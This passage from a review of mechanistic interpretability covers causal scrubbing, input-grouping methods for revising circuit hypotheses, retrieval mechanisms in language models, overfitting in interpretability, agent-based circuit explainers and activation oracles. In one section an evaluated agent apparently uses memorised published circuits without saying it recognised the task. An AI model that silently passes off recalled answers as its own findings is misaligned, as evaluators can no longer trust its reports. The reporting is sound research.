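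In the usual informal account, the query is the current token, "urs". The key comes from a head in the previous layer that records the preceding token at each position. The value is the token to be copied, "ley". The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a small network with two layers of eight heads. When the researchers gave its two induction heads unrelated text, the network's prediction error rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this 0.053 difference each version of the hypothesis recovered.

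| Version | What it adds or changes | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal account | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First revision | The average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Second | The last three tokens count for the query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Third | The previous-token head, and three heads that look at copies of the current token, run untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
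| Fourth | Those three heads act as if they looked only at the current token; the key is as in the second revision | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Fifth | The previous-token head behaves differently around certain words and punctuation | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three, so testing the parts separately showed which one was limiting the hypothesis most. At first this was the query. The heads might match more than one token, since both "D" and "urs" are repeated in the Dursley example, and this idea led to the second revision. The researchers then noticed in the attention patterns that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Replacing a pattern with one from another text had destroyed this behaviour.

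The third revision has the highest score, but the researchers were not satisfied with it because it makes no claim about what the untouched heads do. They accepted a lower score for the fourth, which does. Claiming less can raise this kind of score, so a revision that gains five points may be a worse hypothesis than the one it replaces. The same trade-off appeared in a second network, which classified sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A basic claim about its heads recovered 88% of performance when combined with one more detailed claim, 84% when combined with another, and 72% when combined with both.

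Even 72% is a weaker result than it appears, because the zero point on that scale is the error with shuffled labels, which is very large for a network that is nearly always certain. At 72%, the error was 1.22, while a rule that ignored the brackets and always gave the same probability would have had an error of only 0.57.

Redwood listed several limits:

- Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values, so it can't test a claim about a continuous quantity by using inputs that are nearly equal.
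- It needs suitable inputs in the dataset. If only one text has a certain name at three particular positions, there is nothing to swap it with.
- It can't distinguish two properties that always occur together.
- It may accept a hypothesis that leaves out something important. For instance, a network may have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these components only do harm, so a hypothesis that ignores them can seem to explain everything.

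A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret scores such as 20% or 50%. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but lower scores might mean that an explanation was too incomplete to be useful. Redwood soon stopped working on interpretability, partly because of these results. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later noted that others had done little follow-up work, perhaps because the method makes explanations look bad. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the method as a popular way to check a circuit, but more recent work on revising hypotheses builds on interchange interventions.

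### Finding a missing variable by grouping inputs

If a hypothesis is right for only some inputs, we can look for those inputs. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues built a graph with 1,000 inputs as its points and linked two inputs if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. They then looked for the largest set in which every input was linked to every other. The hypothesis was exactly right on that set. This requirement is strict because one failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set.

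Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned this idea into a method for improving hypotheses. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a candidate mapping for a variable, for instance with DAS.
3. Test swaps between all pairs of inputs, link the pairs that succeed in both directions, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
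4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and use it to work out what the groups have in common.

The method was tested on the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", which has the same form as the earlier example of two algorithms that agree on every input. GPT-2 small received six tokens, where $o_1$ means that the third and fifth tokens differ, $o_2$ that the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ that the second and fourth are the same. After training, the network was right 99.7% of the time.

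Li and colleagues deliberately started with a poor hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. As expected, DAS found this variable almost perfectly at the last position. It also found a mapping at an earlier position in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. Grouping the inputs at this earlier position separated those where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always false from those where it was always true.

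The split makes sense if the earlier place carries only $o_3$. When "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, the answer equals $o_3$, so transferring $o_3$ also transfers the answer. The two differ when $o_3$ is false in both runs and "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true in the base but false in the source. The answer-only hypothesis then predicts that the swap will change the answer to "false", whereas a swap that transfers only $o_3$ leaves it at "true".

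We can also calculate the IIA we would expect if this location perfectly carried only $o_3$, one part of the formula. Suppose $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each true half the time. Swapping $o_3$ then produces a different output from the one the answer-only hypothesis predicts when $o_3$ is false in the source and the two runs differ on "$o_1$ and $o_2$". This happens in 0.5 × 0.375, or about 19%, of swaps, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. A separate search also found $o_3$ at this location.

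The high score inside the second group isn't evidence of anything, because every answer in that group is "true", so moving $o_3$ from one run to another can't change the output. The failures between the groups show that the hypothesis should include "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a separate variable.

Li and colleagues added this variable and repeated the procedure. DAS found it almost perfectly at one position in layer 7 and less well at an earlier position in layer 5. Grouping the inputs at the earlier position separated them by $o_1$, so they could split the new variable into $o_1$ and $o_2$. In two rounds, they recovered the whole formula from a hypothesis that contained only the answer.

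The researchers conclude that the network uses this formula rather than its rival, "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)". The evidence for this formula is good, but they report searches only for its variables, and both algorithms could in principle pass such a search. The recovery also relied on knowing what to look for, because the researchers recognised the groups by comparing them with the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, which they had defined themselves.

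### Groups that do not improve the hypothesis

Given a prompt such as "People in Paris speak", Llama-3.1-8B must name a language. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that encodes a city's language separately from its country, continent, time zone and coordinates. They used a version of DAS that rewards a swap for changing the language and penalises it for changing anything else. On new pairs of cities, the IIA was only 14.3%.

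When Li and colleagues grouped the cities, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities each formed a group with an IIA of about 98%. The other cities stayed in a mixed group with a very low IIA. They conclude that the search separated language from the other properties only by collapsing most of the information about language into a few broad clusters.

The 98% is weak evidence even for these clusters. If both cities are English-speaking, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would also pass. The grouping shows that the mapping fails on almost any swap that should change the language. Unlike in the logic task, it doesn't suggest a new variable, and the fault may lie in the mapping rather than the hypothesis.

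Li and colleagues state two limits of their method. Someone must first specify the task and a candidate hypothesis, so they describe the method as a structured search over programs rather than automatic interpretation. They have also tested it mostly on hypotheses with one variable. With several interacting variables, small errors may accumulate until no large group has a high IIA.

### How language models retrieve paired items

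Researchers have revised one hypothesis about real language models several times. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a network has to find the person paired with "pie". The usual hypothesis was that it finds the pair's position in the list, here the second, and then retrieves the person at that position. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks of this kind, which use labels such as "first" and "second", but the stories they studied had only two characters.

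In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. They compared the positional hypothesis with two others. In the "lexical" mechanism, the network carries the word in the question and finds the group that contains it. In the "reflexive" mechanism, it carries a pointer to the answer itself and uses the pointer to find the answer in the text.

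A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism when the question asks for an earlier item in a group, because information flows only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the network can't store "tea" at the position of "Tim", so it can't find "Tim" by looking for a position marked "tea". But it can carry a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and retrieve it there when the question mentions tea.

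To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of inputs like this one:

- **Base:** The text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and then asks what Tim loves.
- **Source:** The text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and then asks what Ann loves.

They copied the activations at the last position from the source run into the base run, at a layer just before the network retrieves the answer.

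| What the swap transfers | Predicted answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| The position, "second" | Jam |
| The word in the question, "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional prediction was right almost every time for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the predicted position, so the network still represents position there, but imprecisely. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained most of the rest. With only two or three groups, every group is at or near an end, which is why earlier tests supported the simpler hypothesis.

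The test for the reflexive mechanism could not distinguish copying the word "pie" from copying a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which didn't appear in the base text. After the swap, the network did not answer "cod", which is what we would expect if the swap had copied a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When they made the swap one layer later, the network did answer "cod", so it wasn't just avoiding words missing from the text.

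Their revised high-level model gives each group $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the position, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group. The weights $w$ determine how much each mechanism contributes.

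They fitted the weights to the average results of swaps for 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and used half of the rest for the final test. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted and actual probabilities match exactly, the revised model scored 0.95 on average. The purely positional model scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 scored by a model that gives every group the same probability.

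Position still matters. The old model puts all its probability on one group, so it scores very poorly when the answer is the group next to it. Removing the positional term from the revised model reduced the score to 0.67, while restricting the term to one exact position gave 0.85. The other terms matter in different cases. Without the lexical term, the score was 0.94 for questions about the first item in a group but 0.75 for questions about the last. Without the reflexive term, the corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.92.

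Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the failure in the middle of the list by plotting the results for each position. Li and colleagues later applied their grouping method to lists of ten groups and found it automatically. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were linked, and the largest group consisted mainly of questions about the first three positions and the last one. A simple rule based on these positions was then used to assign new inputs to the group, and the IIA on those inputs was 90%. A classifier that used features of the network's activations raised this to 98%, so position in the list doesn't quite describe where the hypothesis works. The grouping didn't suggest the lexical or reflexive mechanism, which researchers still had to think of themselves.

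Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) revised the hypothesis further in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, using texts in which each person has several properties, such as "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". A single position can't distinguish Austin from Berlin, since both belong to Jose. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found that the activations for such words form a grid, with the person's number along one direction and the relation's number along another. If Jose is the second person and "living in" is the second relation, Berlin belongs in cell (2, 2). Moving Berlin's activations out of that cell made the network less likely to answer "Berlin", while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

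Newer models may need yet another account. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a task that requires several of these pairings at one token. The smaller models in the study struggled with it, but newer frontier models can do it, which suggests that they have other ways to keep track of items.

### Combining partial algorithms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built their model by combining three simpler ones, following the approach of Pîslar and colleagues. In its original form, that approach assigns each input to a single algorithm. Its main example is a GPT-2 small network trained to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. At any layer, the network might hold the three numbers separately, have added two of them, or have the total.

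Each number could be found separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total could be found. Between those layers, every hypothesis except the total had an intermediate score that changed gradually. The total scored perfectly at every layer, but only trivially, because a large enough subspace can carry everything that affects the answer. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that at a middle layer, such as layer 7, the network has already added two numbers for some inputs but not for others.

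To find out which inputs belong to which algorithm, they test swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs and give each pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two directions succeed. They then choose a minimum IIA and follow a simple procedure:

1. For each algorithm, rank the inputs by how well their swaps succeed, and add them to a group one at a time for as long as the group's average stays above the minimum.
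2. Keep the algorithm with the largest group and set those inputs aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no algorithm meets the minimum.

Any inputs left over go to the trivial algorithm that has only the total, so they don't count towards the strength of the combined hypothesis. Raising the minimum makes the hypothesis more faithful but reduces the number of inputs it covers.

In a second task, the network evaluated logical formulas, with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm in the main comparisons covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the minimum IIA to 0.8, every algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs. A researcher who treated 0.8 as a pass would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

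The procedure can produce a group of inputs that nobody knows how to describe. If we only have a list of the inputs on which an algorithm works, we can't predict whether it will work on other inputs. That hardly matters when there are only 64 possible inputs, but a language model has far too many to list. So the fourth step of Li and colleagues' method, predicting which group a new input belongs to, is important.

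### When revision becomes fitting to noise

A researcher can make any hypothesis fit the swaps already tested by adding enough exceptions and special cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard methods of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem. When the evidence fits several explanations, the chance of choosing a false one grows with the number and complexity of the candidates.

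Choosing the best of several revisions can raise a score even if none of them is an improvement. Suppose ten revisions all have a true IIA of 0.78, and we test each on its own random sample of 200 swaps. The standard error of each score is about 0.03, so the highest of the ten will average a little over 0.82. Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting its uncertainty too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes tests designed to remain valid when researchers check results repeatedly and choose what to test next along the way.

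Groups can also arise by chance. If we tossed a coin to decide whether to link each pair among 1,000 inputs, the largest group with every pair linked would still have about 15 members. Chance might therefore explain a small group with no obvious common property, but it can't explain a group that contains most of the inputs, like the one in the logic task.

Networks with random weights are again a useful baseline. If we run the same analysis on 20 randomised networks and the real network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The comparison is fair only if we also put the hypothesis through the same rounds of revision on each randomised network. Otherwise, a hypothesis adjusted to fit the real network will do worse on the others.

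The simplest protection is to hold out some data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. Researchers can therefore revise freely on one set of inputs, provided that they then stop changing the algorithm and the mapping and test them on another set. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) similarly requires studies that switch off a single attention head to show a larger effect than for comparable heads, on data not used to choose the head.

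Testing a formula on new inputs of the same kind doesn't show whether it holds for other kinds. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula has 44 adjustable numbers for a list of 20 groups, few compared with the 8,000 combinations it describes. It did well on combinations left out of the fitting, but these all came from the same sentence pattern. As the researchers added filler sentences between the groups, the mixture of mechanisms at first stayed much the same. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the network had almost no information about position in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The three mechanisms may still be the right ones, but weights fitted to short lists would not predict the answers in long texts.

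A revision is more convincing if it predicts a result that nobody used in making it. After Li and colleagues added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to their hypothesis, they looked for it elsewhere in the network and found it almost perfectly at a position that had played no part in the grouping. The "cod" test gave similar support to the reflexive mechanism. The last revision of the induction hypothesis has less support of this kind. The researchers added a list of exceptions, such as quotation marks and the words "a" and "an", after looking at where one head behaved unusually, and this raised the score from 86% to 89%. They also considered the revised version "clearly somewhat wrong" because it treats all the exceptions alike, although the head attends to different places after "a" than it does at "to".

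## Researchers, language-model agents and self-reports as sources of hypotheses

Researchers can only revise a hypothesis that someone has already proposed. For XOR, Méloux and colleagues could list all 56 formulas shallow enough for their network. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, so the right algorithm may never be among the candidates. Most candidates still come from researchers, but some now come from language-model agents, which plan experiments, run code and act on the results over many steps. Others come from language models that describe a network's activations in words.

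### Candidates from researchers

Researchers often start from the task and ask what procedure would solve it, as Wu and colleagues did when they wrote four algorithms for the price question. Researchers also borrow hypotheses from other fields. The hypothesis that BERT works out the relation between two noun phrases came from linguists' accounts of how one sentence can imply another. The model of the two-pairs task came from psychology, and the matrix algorithm for permutations came from a standard branch of mathematics.

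Candidate algorithms from these sources tend to be short, to give the correct answer every time, and to use the same procedure for every input. The algorithm a trained network learns need not have any of these properties. For example, Alpaca got 15% of the price questions wrong, and the hypothesis about paired items (find the position, then retrieve the person) failed in the middle of long lists.

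Addition shows the bias well because everyone learns a method for it at school. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) asks whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct adds long numbers as people do, digit by digit with carries, or extracts patterns without following any algorithm. The answer was neither. The paper describes a process more complex than pattern matching or memory retrieval, but doesn't equate it with the human method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists other accounts that researchers have proposed for language models:

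- One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit.
- Many neurons each apply a simple rule of thumb, such as detecting that the result is a multiple of 5.
- The network places numbers on a helix and adds them with a version of the clock algorithm.

*Modular Arithmetic* itself argues for separate circuits for each digit position.

A network can also hold the inputs to a textbook method without carrying it out. School addition works out the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) looked for these three digits in a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. At the position where the model gives its answer, a linear probe could read the last digit of each number but could barely read the last digit of the sum. The probe might have missed a digit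 stored in a non-linear form, but the result doesn't support the hypothesis that the model uses the school method.

A wrong candidate algorithm from a textbook does little harm by itself, because tests can reject it. The greater risk is that researchers accept it because nobody proposed the right one. They can reduce this risk by examining the network before writing any candidates. Stander and colleagues arrived at their coset-based explanation of the permutation network this way.

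### An agent that explains circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called HYVE, short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". It takes a previously identified circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and explains the circuit one component at a time.

To score the explanations, Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings they knew. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from RASP programs and then retrained to make the weights more like those of ordinary networks. The programs show what each of the 163 components does.

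One of these networks reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer detects each "x", and an attention head averages the results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HYVE explained the MLP layer in four steps:

1. **Observe:** It wrote code to compare the layer's outputs for different letters. The outputs for "x" were about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which were no more than 0.07 apart from one another.
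2. **Hypothesize:** It proposed that the layer signals at every position whether the letter is "x".
3. **Validate:** It replaced the layer's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. The swaps had about 97% and 99% of the full effect.
4. **Explain:** After working through every component, it gave each one a label from a fixed list, wrote a short description of it, and described the task as a whole.

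The third step is an interchange intervention. The hypothesis amounts to a variable with two values and a location. When the evidence contradicts a hypothesis or is unclear, HYVE must reject the hypothesis and propose another, up to a limit of three. HYVE receives the list of labels only at the last step, so the labels can't shape its hypotheses.

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the written descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counted.

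| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component labels correct | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions correct | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The best scores for labels and tasks, 79% and 83%, come from different models, and both should be compared with a baseline. There are only five labels, two for attention heads and three for MLP layers. If we gave every head and layer the most common label for its type, we would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%, without any experiments, and Qwen-3-Coder scored barely better than that.

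The task score is even weaker evidence about mechanisms. HYVE is given examples of the task and instructed to trust them if they conflict with what it has found inside the network. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, without HYVE's fixed steps. It described as many tasks correctly as HYVE did (77%), but intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four.

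Khan and colleagues trace most failures to validation rather than to the first hypothesis. For a sample of 17 components, people rated how well each first hypothesis followed from the observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. The three stronger models averaged 1.94, but their plans for testing the hypotheses scored lower, at 1.71 (GPT-5.4), 1.41 (Gemini) and 1.24 (Claude). In one case, the hypothesis was that a layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but the plan never tested whether the layer used earlier words. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of simple programming errors.

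A hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong, so these ratings don't show that the first hypotheses were mostly correct. Runs without the validation stage, in which HYVE kept its first hypothesis, are better evidence. In those runs, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude and 3 with GPT-5.4, but most of the score remained.

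Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark but the worst on a circuit from a real language model. Khan and colleagues gave HYVE a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often treated activations that merely correlated with the answer as causes of it. The benchmark's small circuits, which were built from programs, apparently offered fewer chances to make this mistake.

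HYVE also depends on the choices of whoever found the circuit. Mahale obtained thousands of different circuits for one task by changing the search settings, and an agent that receives only one of them cannot detect the others.

### Comparing agents with published analyses

Most real networks have no known program to check an explanation against, so the obvious alternative is to compare agents' explanations with those of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, collected six published circuit analyses and gave the circuits to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent repeatedly wrote three to five hypotheses, chose experiments and read the results. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. It then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. Another language model, GPT-5,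 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the experts'.

The agent did fairly well, but it had no consistent advantage over a much simpler "one-shot" system. In that system, Claude received a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt and explained the component immediately.

Haklay and colleagues argue that the comparison with experts is unreliable. Experts had labelled one attention head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent may therefore lose points for correctly disagreeing with the experts' label.

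An agent may also know the published answer. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the best-known circuit, which handles the sentences about John and Mary, and describe what each one does. Claude's knowledge was easy to miss because it never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. The judge, GPT-5, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

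The researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones to find out how much the system relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that memory alone can't explain the performance. The earlier lack of change is harder to interpret, because Claude might have been drawing on memory or might still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

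Khan and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using little-known circuits and leaving out the two that perform this famous task. Haklay and colleagues instead propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the network. For each pair of heads, they exchange the weights that determine where a head attends (called KQ) and, separately, those that determine what information it passes on (OV). They then calculate a distance:

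$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD measures how much an exchange changes the network's probabilities for the next token. The distances give each head a silhouette score for any grouping of the heads. If a head's average distance is 0.2 to the rest of its own group and 0.4 to the nearest other group, it scores (0.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.5. A head that is closer to another group than to its own scores below 0. The table gives the average score for five of the circuits.

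| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Who receives it, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groupings usually score best, which suggests that the test measures something real and that these groupings are better than their doubtful labels might imply. The agent's results varied between runs, and its best groupings of the acronym circuit scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16, so researchers could use the test to choose among an agent's runs.

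However, the test evaluates only the grouping. If an agent correctly separates heads that copy a name from heads that suppress one but swaps the two groups' descriptions, its score stays the same. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job on activations in different formats, and exchanging their weights would then wrongly suggest that their jobs differ.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a clearer gain from repeated testing. To explain a feature, their agent starts from a one-shot description, revises it up to four times in response to new test texts, and ranks all the versions on seven measures. A revised version ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

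These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each original competes with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. Individual examples are more persuasive. The original description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, while the revisions identified informal French, which was the feature's main trigger.

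### Agents that choose what to study

Newer agents are better at finding candidate features than at finding features that affect the output. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese, and asked them to find which of 131,072 features in a Gemma model best represents it. The agents designed their own test texts. Features were scored out of 100 on how well they distinguished the concept from similar material, such as English texts about Portuguese. The best agent scored 93, and features chosen by experts scored 99.

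Tan and colleagues then amplified each feature to see whether the model's output moved towards the concept. The best agent scored 31 on this measure, compared with 58 for the experts. Part of the gap might be due to the procedure, which set the strength of amplification differently for the agents' features and the experts'. But they also found that agents often misread their own measurements. A feature that responds to Portuguese carries information about the language but doesn't necessarily cause the model to write in it, so accurately describing when a feature is active is only a first step towards a hypothesis about what it does.

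*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of four agents that chooses its own research questions within a topic that a person supplies. One agent proposes hypotheses, using a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields. The others run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. People still set the goal and the criteria for success.

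One of its projects examined how language models separate facts from people's beliefs. A model that can correctly say the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey may answer "Los Angeles" to the same question after reading that James believes it is there. It may also make the opposite mistake and answer "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Mechanist proposed that different attention heads support the two kinds of answer. In Pythia-1B, switching off one head reduced accuracy on the belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00.

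Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads" and relate the two mistakes to effects psychologists have found in people, whose judgements of fact are sometimes distorted by other people's beliefs, and vice versa. The experiments separate the two kinds of answer, but a model that simply repeated the place named in the prompt would also be right about James and wrong about the facts. The three heads might therefore help the model recall a fact despite what the prompt mentions, without tracking who believes what. Stories in which two people hold different beliefs, like those of Prakash and colleagues, would help distinguish these hypotheses.

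Mechanist's access to a broad database of AI studies may help with the shortage of candidates. When the researchers removed the database, the system's hypotheses covered a narrower range of ideas, and the range stopped growing sooner as the system produced more of them. The researchers measured the range by how far apart the hypotheses were in a numerical representation of their text. Two hypotheses can differ in wording and subject and still propose the same kind of mechanism, so this measure is only a rough guide to whether the right algorithm is more likely to be among the candidates.

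A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, also scored the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, and ranked Mechanist's above those of Claude Code and an earlier automated scientist. These scores reflect how promising the hypotheses look, not whether they are true. The evidence about Mechanist's experiments is stronger. Mechanist received only the central claims of 16 recent papers and designed its own tests of them. Human experts scored Mechanist at 83% to 92% on four aspects of reliability, roughly 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Code.

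### Descriptions from the model under study

Another possible source is the network itself, but without special training, language models explain how they work poorly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B what its answer would be without the hint. The hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6%.

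They then trained copies of the model on the results of such experiments. They did the same for activation patching, in which they might run the model on "Paris is the capital of" while replacing some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. The table shows how often each prediction was completely right.

| Model making the prediction | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of patching activations |
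|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same results | 58.1% | 54.1% |

A high-level model should predict the results of interchange interventions, and here the researchers could check every prediction by running the experiment. But the trained model outputs only the predicted result, without variables or a rule that someone could apply to a new case. It could help researchers choose which experiments to run, but they would still have to find the algorithm.

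Li, Guo and colleagues argue that models have "privileged access" to their own workings, since Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour better than Llama did. But their results on describing features suggest that another model with similar activations may have the same advantage. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, while Qwen3-8B did worse.

Fluent descriptions are harder to check than predictions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines methods in which one language model receives another's activations and answers questions about them. A typical test uses activations from a text about the United States and asks for the country's currency. The answering model did at least as well when it received the original text instead of the activations. With Llama, the best activation-based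 method and the text-only model both averaged 64% accuracy. With Mistral's Ministral, the best activation-based method averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%.

In such a test, the second model may therefore answer correctly by recovering the text and using its own knowledge. When the researchers made the two models' knowledge differ, the second often gave answers that the first could not have known. The text-only comparison is a useful control for any claim about what a network "thinks", because a description that someone could have written from the prompt alone isn't evidence about the network.

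Researchers call some models of this kind "activation oracles". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that existing oracles give vague answers, make things up, and are hard to evaluate because of the problem of recovered text. Their improved training made the oracles easier to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations.

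Oracles may be better at choosing between hypotheses than at proposing them. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, trained secret words into models and asked four oracles to find them. All four were more accurate when they scored a list of possible words than when they had to produce the word themselves, and the scores were also the best guide to which answers were right. But someone has to write the list first, so scoring does not solve the original shortage of candidates.

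Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need questions or lists. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. They measure success by the share of variation that survives the round trip:

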